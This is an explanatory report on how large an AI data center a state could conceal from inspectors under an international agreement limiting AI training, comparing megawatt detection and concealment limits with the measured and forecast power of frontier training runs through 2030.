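# How Large an AI Data Center Could a State Hide at One Site? Megawatt Limits Compared with Frontier Training Runs

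## What are the units, and what does it mean to hide a data center?

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers, their power supply and their cooling. An AI data center runs on specialized chips, either graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly Nvidia's, or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. Developers use these sites to train AI models and then to run the finished models for users. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers over something like a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic operations, and the largest runs occupy many thousands of chips for months. The chips use so much electricity that Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of the largest sites, ranks the sites by their power in megawatts (MW).

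### Why hidden sites matter to an agreement

Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would cap the size of training runs, because they think the most powerful models could cause catastrophes. Governments are not close to signing one. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 the United States and China were still working out how to warn each other about AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Their negotiators had discussed an emergency notification mechanism in September, but it was not yet operational.

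A state that limits its own AI training while a rival secretly continues is at a disadvantage, so each side would want to check on the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides that checking into four jobs. For declared computing, inspectors would check whether a state produced its models the way it claims and whether those models have the required properties. They would also look for undeclared computing, both in known data centers and in hidden ones. A cheat would pick whichever of the four routes carries the least risk, so the agreement is only as strong as its weakest check. Inspectors could count every chip at every declared site and still learn very little if the rival had a second set of chips elsewhere.

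In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for agreements or ways to verify them. They concluded that finding hidden capacity is the part most likely to fail as violations require less computing, and found that it receives less attention in the proposals than policing declared sites does.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track AI chips than search for data centers, because only a handful of companies can make the chips. A state could also split its computing across, for example, twenty sites of 5,000 chips each, and they expect that it could hide each one. They allow that searching may work if only data centers above roughly 50,000 chips are a concern. Searching therefore has its best chance against a single large site. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if new chips were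 tracked perfectly, the search could be limited to one sweep for existing chips when the agreement begins. That sweep would still be necessary, and nobody has kept a central register of the millions of AI chips already sold.

Possible observers differ mainly in the access they need. Satellites need no permission. Aircraft and drones capture more detail, but the suspected state can refuse them access to its airspace. Getting electricity records requires the utility's help. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications and break into networks, and an agreement could add protected whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues treat intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews as independent layers of verification and satellite images as a supplement, though they concede that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret and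 how loyal they are. Independent researchers, such as those at Epoch AI, also search using commercial satellite images, building permits and news reports.

### From chips to megawatts

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is power multiplied by time. A site that draws 1 MW for an hour uses 1 megawatt-hour.

An Nvidia H100, the field's standard GPU for comparisons, draws about 0.7 kilowatts (kW) at full load. The processors, memory and networking parts in its server also draw power, as do the switches, storage and management machines that the servers depend on. IT power is the total for all this equipment, including the GPUs. Facility power is IT power plus cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Engineers call the ratio of facility power to IT power the power usage effectiveness, or PUE.

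Epoch AI has estimated each step for Nvidia's GB200 systems, a generation newer than the H100. Servers draw 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, all IT equipment draws 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the facility at its peak draws 1.4 times the IT power. The facility's peak power is thus 2.44 times that of its GPUs. A site drawing 100 MW at its peak has about 71 MW for IT equipment, and about 41 MW of that reaches the GPUs. The last step varies most from site to site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, and notes that Google's ratio averaged 1.09 over 2025.

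Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides a site's peak speed by that of one H100, which is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. It believes most frontier training now uses this format. An H100 is only about half as fast on 16-bit numbers.

For clusters built from H100s themselves, a fair working estimate is 1.3 to 1.5 kW per H100e. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the chip's 0.7 kW by 1.82 to account for the rest of the IT equipment, which gives 1.27 kW of IT power. Specialized AI facilities had an average PUE of 1.14 in 2023, which raises the figure to 1.45 kW of facility power. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kW each, counting servers and switches.

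Newer chips need less power per H100e. At the five largest sites in Epoch AI's late-2026 data, IT power per H100e ranges from 0.81 kW at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.27 kW at the Indiana site where Amazon runs its own Trainium chips for Anthropic. The other three fall between 0.83 and 0.88 kW. These ratios partly reflect Epoch AI's own assumptions, because where it does not know how many chips a site holds, it infers the number from the IT power and the likely chip type. It also expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth only about 80% of the time.

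The conversion from megawatts to computing also changes over time. For clusters planned several years ahead, Epoch AI assumes that computing speed per watt will grow by a factor of 1.26 a year, while Scher and Thiergart cite a factor of 1.6 a year for chips. A site with a fixed power supply can hold twice the computing after three years at the slower rate, or after about eighteen months at the faster rate. Any limit on hidden megawatts therefore allows more hidden computing every year, provided the owner can get new chips.

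Facility power at today's large sites is about 1.3 times IT power. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have 15.7 gigawatts (GW, thousands of MW) of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. At that ratio, one megawatt of facility power supports roughly 600 to 950 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten round this to 1,000, which is slightly high. The table applies the range to some familiar loads. Its household figures assume that the average American home uses 29 kilowatt-hours a day, the figure Ostrovsky gives in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI guide.

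| Facility power | Comparable load | Computing it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | About 830 US homes | 600–950 H100e |
| 10 MW | About 8,300 US homes | 6,000–9,500 H100e |
| 50 MW | A small city such as Albany, New York | 30,000–48,000 H100e |
| 100 MW | About 83,000 US homes | 60,000–95,000 H100e |
| 1,000 MW (1 GW) | The average use of Seattle | 600,000–950,000 H100e |

A site's capacity limits the power of any training run there, but a run may use much less, so a company that opens a 1 GW campus may not be training at anything near 1 GW. Average consumption at the sites Epoch AI tracks is typically 60–80% of capacity, because equipment stands idle or needs maintenance. Owners also divide a site among training, experiments and serving users. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax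 and Z.ai.

A state that built a hidden site for one purpose could give nearly all of its capacity to one training run, though its researchers would still need somewhere to do their experiments. The site's whole capacity is therefore the right figure to compare with the power of a single frontier run. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is to count buildings as one site if they are less than about 10 km apart and share an owner or operator.

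### Heat

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the site has to release. A 100 MW site running at full power continuously gives off close to 100 MW of heat.

AI hardware is harder to cool than ordinary computing hardware. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a single rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, a little over two meters tall and covering half a square meter of floor, uses more than 100 kW, compared with about 10 kW for a rack in a conventional data center. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to a water circuit, which carries it out of the computer rooms. A chiller then transfers the heat outdoors, either by blowing air over refrigerator coils or through a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. An operator can also discharge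 warm water into a river, but US law restricts this. The equipment for the two common methods stands outside the building or on its roof.

Analysts can therefore estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Someone hiding a site can move, spread out or disguise the heat, but the site will still produce it.

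### What counts as hidden

A site has only some chance of staying hidden for a given length of time. The period that matters runs from the first earthworks to the end of the training run. If the other side finds the site after that, the model already exists and its owner can copy it elsewhere.

Construction can be the longer part of the time a site must stay hidden. Epoch AI estimates that building the Abilene campus takes around two years and a few thousand workers. xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in Memphis in 122 days, but it built in the open, and a builder who had to disguise every delivery would presumably take longer.

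The longer a site must stay hidden, the more likely observers are to find it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they have a 3% chance of finding it in any given month. Over eight months, four to build and four to train, the site stays hidden with probability 0.97^8, or about 78%. With two years of building and six months of training, the probability falls to 0.97^30, or about 40%. In reality the monthly chance would vary, because construction reveals more than steady operation does. An analyst who gets a tip late can also check archived satellite images from the months when the ground was bare.

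How low the odds of success must be to deter a state from cheating is a political judgment. Scher and Thiergart would judge verification by how much harder it makes a violation. For example, they suggest that it should make a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long.

A data center can also be seen without being recognized. Commercial satellites photograph many large buildings, almost none of which are secret AI data centers, so an observer has to pick out the right one. Epoch AI looks for cooling units around the building or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. This method has gaps, since Amazon's standard data center has no obvious external cooling fans and can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

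A data center's size affects how unusual it looks. One with 10,000 H100e fits in about 2,000 square meters, and an array of cooling towers looks strange on a building that small. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. With 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket.

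Electricity records have the same weakness. A data center draws a steady load day and night, but so do cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and many factories. Cryptocurrency mines may be the best cover, since they are also buildings full of computers. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. An observer could know a mine's location and power draw for years without learning that its owner had replaced the mining machines with AI chips. Recognizing an AI data center also doesn't reveal who is using it, which Epoch AI often cannot determine even for sites that nobody is hiding.

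The detection threshold is the size of the smallest site that observers reliably find when no one is concealing it. The concealment limit is the size of the largest site that a determined state could plausibly keep from being found or recognized for long enough to build it and complete a useful run. Disguise raises the concealment limit above the detection threshold, by an amount that is hard to estimate from public evidence. Whether a single hidden site could threaten an agreement depends on how the concealment limit compares with training-run power, the megawatts that one frontier run draws. Both must be in the same unit, because mixing IT power with facility power introduces an error of 20–50%.

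## How much power have frontier training runs drawn so far?

The largest training run with a public power estimate drew about 150 MW. It produced Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a cluster that drew about 22 MW. Both figures are estimates of peak facility power from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry.

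Developers rarely publish how much power a training run drew. Analysts estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by the power each type draws, using chip information that a company may announce or a reporter may learn. Few estimates exist because this information often stays inside the company. The table gives estimates by EPRI and Epoch AI for four well-known models. The chip count for DeepSeek-V3 is inferred from its power, at 1.45 kW per chip.

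| Model | Developer | Released | Chips | Peak facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Undisclosed | About 22 MW |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | About 2,000 of the H100's class | About 3 MW |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | At least 100,000 H100s | About 150 MW |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | At least 100,000 H100s | About 150 MW, possibly more |

DeepSeek-V3 used far less compute than the largest training runs of its time, so it was not a frontier run. It still equaled or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, while drawing roughly as much power as 2,500 American homes. The power draw of frontier runs therefore reflects how much the leading companies use, and a developer who accepts being somewhat behind them can manage with much less.

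### Working out the power of Grok 3

xAI trained Grok 3 in Memphis, Tennessee, at a data center it named Colossus. On their own, 100,000 H100s draw 70 MW. Multiplying by 1.82 for the other IT equipment gives 127 MW of IT power, and multiplying again by a PUE of 1.14 gives 145 MW of facility power, close to the 150 MW that EPRI reports. The cluster drew about 5% of the local utility's peak demand.

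The last multiplier is the least certain. Epoch AI's peak ratio of total to IT power for companies of this kind, 1.4, would raise the result to 178 MW. Its site database also gives a slightly higher IT power for Colossus, 139 MW in September 2024, when the site held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 195 MW. If xAI used 100,000 chips, a reasonable estimate is 145 to 195 MW.

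Training Grok 4 may have drawn as much as about 290 MW. That is the draw of a run on all 200,000 H100e at the site, which xAI had doubled to that size by mid-February 2025, but EPRI could not establish how many chips were running during the training. Even so, EPRI thought it unlikely in August 2025 that any released model had needed substantially more power than Grok 3 or Grok 4.

The estimate of Grok 3's training compute, about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, is consistent with a run on 100,000 H100s. Together, those chips can perform about 10^20 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at full speed they would finish in 46 days. Chips never sustain their peak speed in training. At 46% of peak the run would take 100 days, and EPRI reports that many of the largest runs now last at least that long. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because analysts often work out a closed model's compute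 from its chip count.

### How fast training power has grown

From GPT-4 to Grok 3, training compute rose about twentyfold and power only about sevenfold. Newer chips do more work per watt, and longer runs spread the work over more days. EPRI puts the relationship this way:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

In its example, compute grows by a factor of 4 a year, run length by 1.26 and chip efficiency by 1.4, so power grows by a factor of about 2.27 a year (4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4)).

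Epoch AI measured the trend directly and got nearly the same answer. The power of frontier runs grew by a factor of 2.2 a year between 2018 and 2025, doubling about every ten and a half months. That estimate covers models that ranked in the top five by training compute when released. Using the top ten and going back fifteen years, Epoch AI got 2.1, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.3. It reported that the largest runs had passed 100 MW by August 2025.

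The two methods agree partly by luck. Run length grew by 26% a year across a broad set of notable models since 2010, but by about 50% a year among the ten largest since 2018. Using the 50% rate in the formula gives growth by a factor of 1.9 a year instead of 2.27. EPRI acknowledges that its inputs come from datasets that do not match exactly. The measured factor of 2.2 is the better number for the past because it does not depend on separating the causes of growth.

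GPT-4 and Grok 3 alone would suggest that power grew faster, by a factor of about 2.7 a year. But two models are too few to show that the trend sped up, particularly since xAI, which trained Grok 3, built its data center unusually quickly.

### The record for a single site

More data exist on AI supercomputers than on individual training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. It includes a system if it stood on one continuous campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it opened. Power requirements among the ten highest-performing systems at any given time doubled every year.

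Computing performance grew faster, by a factor of 2.5 a year. Each year owners bought 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was about 1.6 times as fast. At the start of 2019, the leading system with the most chips was Summit, a scientific supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648. By March 2025 it was Colossus, with 200,000 chips and a power requirement of about 300 MW. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs, so they could have missed a machine larger than Colossus. A few omissions would have less effect on the growth rate.

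For the period since then, Epoch AI tracks individual data centers. In September 2026 it found that the record for IT power at one site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. These are the sites that set the record, with the two changes since that finding.

| Date | Largest known site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 278 MW |
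| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW |

Doubling every ten months means growing 2.3-fold a year, almost the same as the historical rate for training runs. Using only the first and last rows gives a doubling time of nearly twelve months. The largest site now has about five times the IT power of the largest site in August 2024.

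The record for computing capacity has grown faster still, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI, or growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. Computing per watt at the record-holding sites has therefore improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which matches the 40% annual improvement in hardware given in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Papillion used about 3 kW of IT power per H100e in August 2024, and two years later Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kW.

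### The largest sites now

Epoch AI now estimates the power capacity of Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, up from the 946 MW it gave for several months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, still listed the site at 946 MW and ranked it second to New Carlisle. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised the estimate and ranked Colossus 2 first.

The new figure is higher because Epoch AI counted more chips. Its estimate of the site's computing rose by a similar proportion, from 1.11 million to 1.48 million H100e. The increase is not the difference between IT power and facility power, though the ratio of about 1.3 makes the two easy to confuse. At about 2.5 H100e each, the added computing corresponds to about 144,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of the site from August 2026, had projected that a third building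 would bring it to 1,531 MW by early 2027. The new figure would be about halfway between the earlier one and that projection.

The older figure of 946 MW is easier to trace. Before selling shares to the public, SpaceX filed a document with US regulators that listed 110,000 Nvidia chips using 210 MW, another 110,000 using 220 MW, and at least 220,000 more using over 400 MW, for a total of about 830 MW. Epoch AI assumed this was the power of the servers and multiplied it by 1.14 to include the remaining IT equipment. The cooling equipment that analysts could see would have supported about 850 MW of IT power, and the power supply about 900 MW. Both are slightly below the estimate but well within its margin of error.

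Company claims about Colossus 2 need more caution. Musk spoke of a gigawatt when the site began operating in January 2026, but satellite images showed enough cooling for only 350 MW, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*, a Russian trade-press report. Epoch AI puts the site at 239 MW at that date. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional electricity supplier, has since connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Musk said the connection would add almost a gigawatt, but the supplier did not confirm that figure, according to Skidmore (2026), *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*. It is also unclear how much of the equipment SpaceX has installed around Memphis has electricity. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google's 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months* reports an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that Colossus 2 could be more than 300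 MW short of the power it needs.

Epoch AI ranks OpenAI's Abilene campus (824 MW), Meta's Prometheus (676 MW) and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (636 MW) behind Colossus 2 and New Carlisle. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the Abilene estimate rose from 421 MW to 618 MW on October 28 because of a revision, then to 824 MW on November 1 because of new construction. All of these figures are IT power. Colossus 2's facility power is an estimated 1.5 to 1.9 GW.

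The largest site Epoch AI knows of outside the United States is much smaller. It is DayOne's Nusajaya data center in Malaysia, which Epoch AI lists at 473 MW. Huawei's site at Horinger, in China's Inner Mongolia region, has about 170 MW of IT power. That supports only 81,000 H100e, because Huawei's Ascend chips need about two and a half times as much power as the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 for the same computing. A Chinese site may therefore have less than half the computing capacity of an American site with the same power.

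These are only the largest *known* sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported covering 86 sites with 44% of the world's AI computing. Very large American campuses are unlikely to be missing, because their owners say a lot about them, but the ranking is less reliable for countries where companies publish little.

### How much of a site goes to one run

None of the companies has disclosed what share of a gigawatt site it has used for a single training run. There is also no public estimate of the compute used to train the closed models that the leading companies released in 2026. The data on training-run power therefore end in 2025, while the data on sites continue to the present.

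The size of the largest site, Colossus 2, does not show how much power a single training run draws, because several companies share the site. Epoch AI lists its users as Anthropic, the coding-software company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division. SpaceX has also rented all of Colossus 1, where it trained Grok 3, to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates that agreement to May 2026 and puts the site at 340 MW of IT power. Anthropic could be using it for one large run, thousands of small experiments or answering users' requests, and the site would look much the same from outside. In August 2025, Epoch AI judged that the industry split its AI power roughly equally among training, experiments and serving users.

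If the power drawn by the largest training runs keeps growing at its past rate of 2.2 times a year, roughly extrapolating from Grok 3's 150 MW gives about 640 MW of facility power for a frontier run at the end of 2026. Starting instead from 100 MW in August 2025, the low end of EPRI's range for the largest runs at that time, gives about 290 MW.

Extrapolating from compute gives a higher estimate. EPRI reports that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. Growth at that rate from Grok 3 would reach about 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026. Suppose a developer trained a model of that size for 100 days on chips like those at Colossus 2, using 8-bit numbers and getting 46% of peak speed, as in the calculation for Grok 3. The run would need about 600 MW of IT power, or roughly 720 to 900 MW with cooling and losses. Lower-precision arithmetic may not work that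 well in practice, in which case the run would need more power.

A frontier run today may thus draw 300 to 900 MW, assuming developers stayed on trend. OpenAI appears to have left the trend at least once. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. EPRI's estimate for GPT-4.5 was uncertain because OpenAI had described the model only as a new order of magnitude of compute, which could mean about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If other companies also put more effort into the later stages of training smaller models in 2026, the largest run could still draw close to the 150 MW of Grok 3, even though several sites could now support one many times larger.

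A training run can also draw more power than any one site can supply. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, and EPRI reports that developers have synchronized work on a single model across data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. To match such a run, a hidden site would need as much power as all of those sites combined, which could be more than the largest known campus draws.

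## How much power will frontier training runs draw by 2030?

In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest training run would draw 4 to 16 GW of peak facility power by 2030, about 27 to 110 times as much as Grok 3. They picked a starting power for the beginning of 2025, estimated its annual growth, and applied that growth for five years.

### How the forecast works

EPRI fitted a trend line to the power used to train models that ranked in the top five by training compute, going back to 2012, because record-setting runs alone would have provided very few data points. The line describes a typical frontier run, so to approximate the largest one, EPRI raised it by 0.84 standard deviations of the scatter around it, to about the 80th percentile. The raised line reaches about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025.

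The yearly growth comes from the formula given earlier, in which growth in compute is divided by growth in run length and in energy efficiency. For the years to 2030, EPRI used these rates:

- Training compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year, as it has since 2018. The 90% confidence interval is 3.6 to 4.9.
- Energy efficiency grows by a factor of 1.33 to 1.52 a year. The low value is the average of the 26% annual gain across a broad set of AI chips and the 40% gain among the leading ones. The high value adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which could double the work done per watt. Over five years, that doubling raises the annual rate to 52% (1.33 × 2^(1/5)).
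- Run length grows by a factor of 1.10 to 1.20 a year, down from 1.26 to 1.50 in the past.

EPRI expected run length to grow more slowly because many of the largest runs already lasted about 100 days. At 26% a year, a 100-day run would grow to 400 days in six years. That is close to 14 or 15 months, the length at which a developer would do better to wait, because a rival who started later with better chips and algorithms could finish at the same time with a stronger model. Competition favors shorter runs still, as developers release new models every few months. At 15% annual growth, runs would last about 200 days by 2030.

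With compute growing by a factor of 4.2, the two ends of these ranges give:

4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20) = 2.3

4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10) = 2.9

EPRI then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each rate at random, calculates the growth in power and repeats this many times. Half the draws gave growth above a factor of 2.6 a year. A tenth fell below 2.2 and a tenth above 2.9. Five years of growth from 80 MW gives:

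80 MW × 2.2^5 = 4.1 GW

80 MW × 2.9^5 = 16.4 GW

The median rate gives 9.5 GW at the start of 2030, and a run late that year could draw more power. The same calculation gives 180–230 MW at the start of 2026, 390–670 MW at the start of 2027 and 850–1,950 MW at the start of 2028, which EPRI rounds to 1–2 GW.

EPRI assumes roughly 2 kW of facility power for each Nvidia B200, the generation after the H100, so 4 to 16 GW would power 2 to 8 million chips. 16 GW is more than 1% of US generating capacity.

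### The weakest assumptions

The low end of the range comes from extending the past growth rate of 2.2x a year. EPRI's central estimate is higher mainly because EPRI expects training runs to lengthen more slowly than they have, so developers would need more chips to do the same compute in less time.

Developers might instead accept less compute. EPRI acknowledges that its formula treats the three rates as independent when they are not, and says it is debatable whether compute would keep quadrupling if run length grew by only 10% a year. It therefore also presents the past trend as a more conservative forecast.

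The assumption about run length matters a great deal. Epoch AI has since estimated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027 (90% confidence interval 2025 to 2029). Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. In an extreme case, run length would have stopped growing in 2025. If developers made up for this with more chips, compute would still grow by a factor of 4.2 a year and, with efficiency improving 42% a year, the largest run would draw about 18 GW in 2030. If they did not, compute would grow by a factor of about 2.6 a year and the largest run would draw about 1.7 GW.

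The starting power is also uncertain. Grok 3's training run drew about 150 MW around the date when EPRI's line is at 80 MW. If 150 MW is the better starting point, the range for 2030 becomes 8 to 31 GW.

In a forecast based on machines rather than models, a higher starting point can offset slower growth. Pilz and colleagues extended their slower trend, a doubling each year, from the 300 MW of Colossus and projected that the largest machine of 2030 would need 9 GW, according to a summary quoted by the website Human Progress. EPRI's figure for the growth of supercomputer power is 1.95 times a year, which would give only 2.3 GW from the 80 MW starting point.

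### What has happened since August 2025

The public record of training runs neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. As of July 2026, the largest run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If compute had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since Grok 3, the largest run by then would have used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times as much. *Frontier training power draw* (Poleg) charts the highest power in Epoch AI's model database, which was a little over 100 MW in August 2026. That is about twenty times the power used to train GPT-3 in 2020, or growth by a factor of roughly 1.6 a year. But the chart is missing the leading closed models of 2026, so the apparent slowdown may be due entirely to secrecy.

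Data centers provide a better test because satellites can photograph them. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed five American sites likely to pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. If Epoch AI's usual ratios of facility power to IT power hold, three have done so, each two to four months late. New Carlisle passed 1 GW around March instead of January, Colossus 2 by June instead of February, and Abilene in November instead of July. Microsoft's site near Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus, which Epoch AI expected to pass in March and May, are still at about 0.8 GW. Epoch AI's forecast of Colossus 2's computing capacity in 2026 was very close, at 1.4 million H100e compared with about 1.48 million now.

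Epoch AI also estimates how large the biggest sites will be when finished. It includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion is reasonably likely. The facility figures below use its default ratios, which are 1.2 for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft and 1.4 for the others.

| Site | Owner or user | IT power when complete | Facility power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
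| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 MW | About 2.7 GW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, Anthropic | 1,925 MW | About 2.3 GW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle, OpenAI | 1,750 MW | About 2.5 GW | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 1,632 MW | About 2.0 GW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | 1,531 MW | About 2.1 GW | 2027 |

Some of these dates have already moved. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Fairwater to be fully operational by September 2027, but it now expects the second quarter of 2028. The New Mexico project depends on a 2.45 GW gas plant at the site, but the state blocked the pipeline that would have supplied it. Cleanview, a firm that sells data on energy projects, thinks the site will probably miss its 2027 opening target.

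Even if every site in the table opens on time, the largest would fall short of the recent trend. If the record for IT power at one site kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 4 GW by mid-2028. Fairwater would reach a little over half of that. A company could still start and finish a larger site by then, since Epoch AI has seen builders take 1 to 3.6 years to reach 1 GW, but a site twice the size of Fairwater would be hard to build that quickly.

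The planned sites are large enough for training runs, though. EPRI's range for training runs in mid-2028 is 1.3 to 3.3 GW, and Fairwater's 2.7 GW is in the upper half of that range. A single run would have to use nearly the whole campus to draw 2.7 GW.

The efficiency assumption also looks sound so far. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to open in January 2028 with 3.7 million H100e, or about 0.44 kW of IT power for each. Colossus 2 uses nearly twice as much, about 0.85 kW. Efficiency improves in steps as new generations of chips arrive, which has happened about every two years. A 1.9-fold gain over two years is close to 1.4-fold a year, near the middle of EPRI's range. But if Epoch AI is right that most frontier training already uses 8-bit numbers, most of the one-time gain from that switch has already been made and will not recur before 2030.

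Epoch AI (2026) raised one of the forecast's inputs. It now estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and says the trends "appear set to continue through 2030". In EPRI's formula, with the middle values for efficiency and run length, that growth rate gives a run of more than 20 GW. Epoch AI has not adopted a figure that high. Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI in July 2026, says training could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue, which is close to the original median.

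### Why the largest run could draw less

Developers may put a smaller share of their compute into ever larger training runs. Until recently most of it went to pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast amount of human-written text. Developers have since turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, and to inference, or running the finished model. A model that computes for longer before it answers can perform better without a larger training run. According to EPRI, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has said that the gains from larger pretraining runs have leveled off. GPT-5's apparently smaller training run is consistent with that view.

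EPRI still expected training compute to keep growing, arguing that reinforcement learning is itself a form of training and, as OpenAI has reported, works better with more compute. Noam Brown of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have both said that reinforcement learning complements larger pretraining runs. Compute also kept growing through earlier shifts in the field, such as the move from image recognition to language around 2020. These arguments are reasonable, but they come partly from people whose companies sell the resulting models, and they are better evidence for growth in total training compute than for growth in any single run.

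Money is a more definite limit. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, including the chips. A site for the largest run of 2030 would therefore cost about $120 billion at 4.1 GW and almost $500 billion at 16.4 GW, though the owner could spread that cost by using the chips for other work afterward. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also expects the largest models to need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and about 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025. It argues that the spending could be justified if AI automates a significant share of the economy's tasks, and notes that AI companies' revenues were tripling each year. It also says that a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, or shortages of chips or energy could slow growth.

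The evidence on financing is mixed. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or raise money from investors to keep growing at this pace. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

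The forecast requires the computing power used for the largest run to grow faster than chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. In EPRI's central case, the total computing power of the chips used for the largest run must grow by a factor of about 3.65 a year, because longer runs provide only part of the growth in training compute. At these rates, the run's share of the world's AI computing power would increase almost sevenfold over five years. Grok 4 used at most 200,000 of the roughly 15 million H100e that companies had received by late 2025, or a little over 1%. A sevenfold increase would take that share to about 9%, which is possible but would leave fewer chips for experiments and users.

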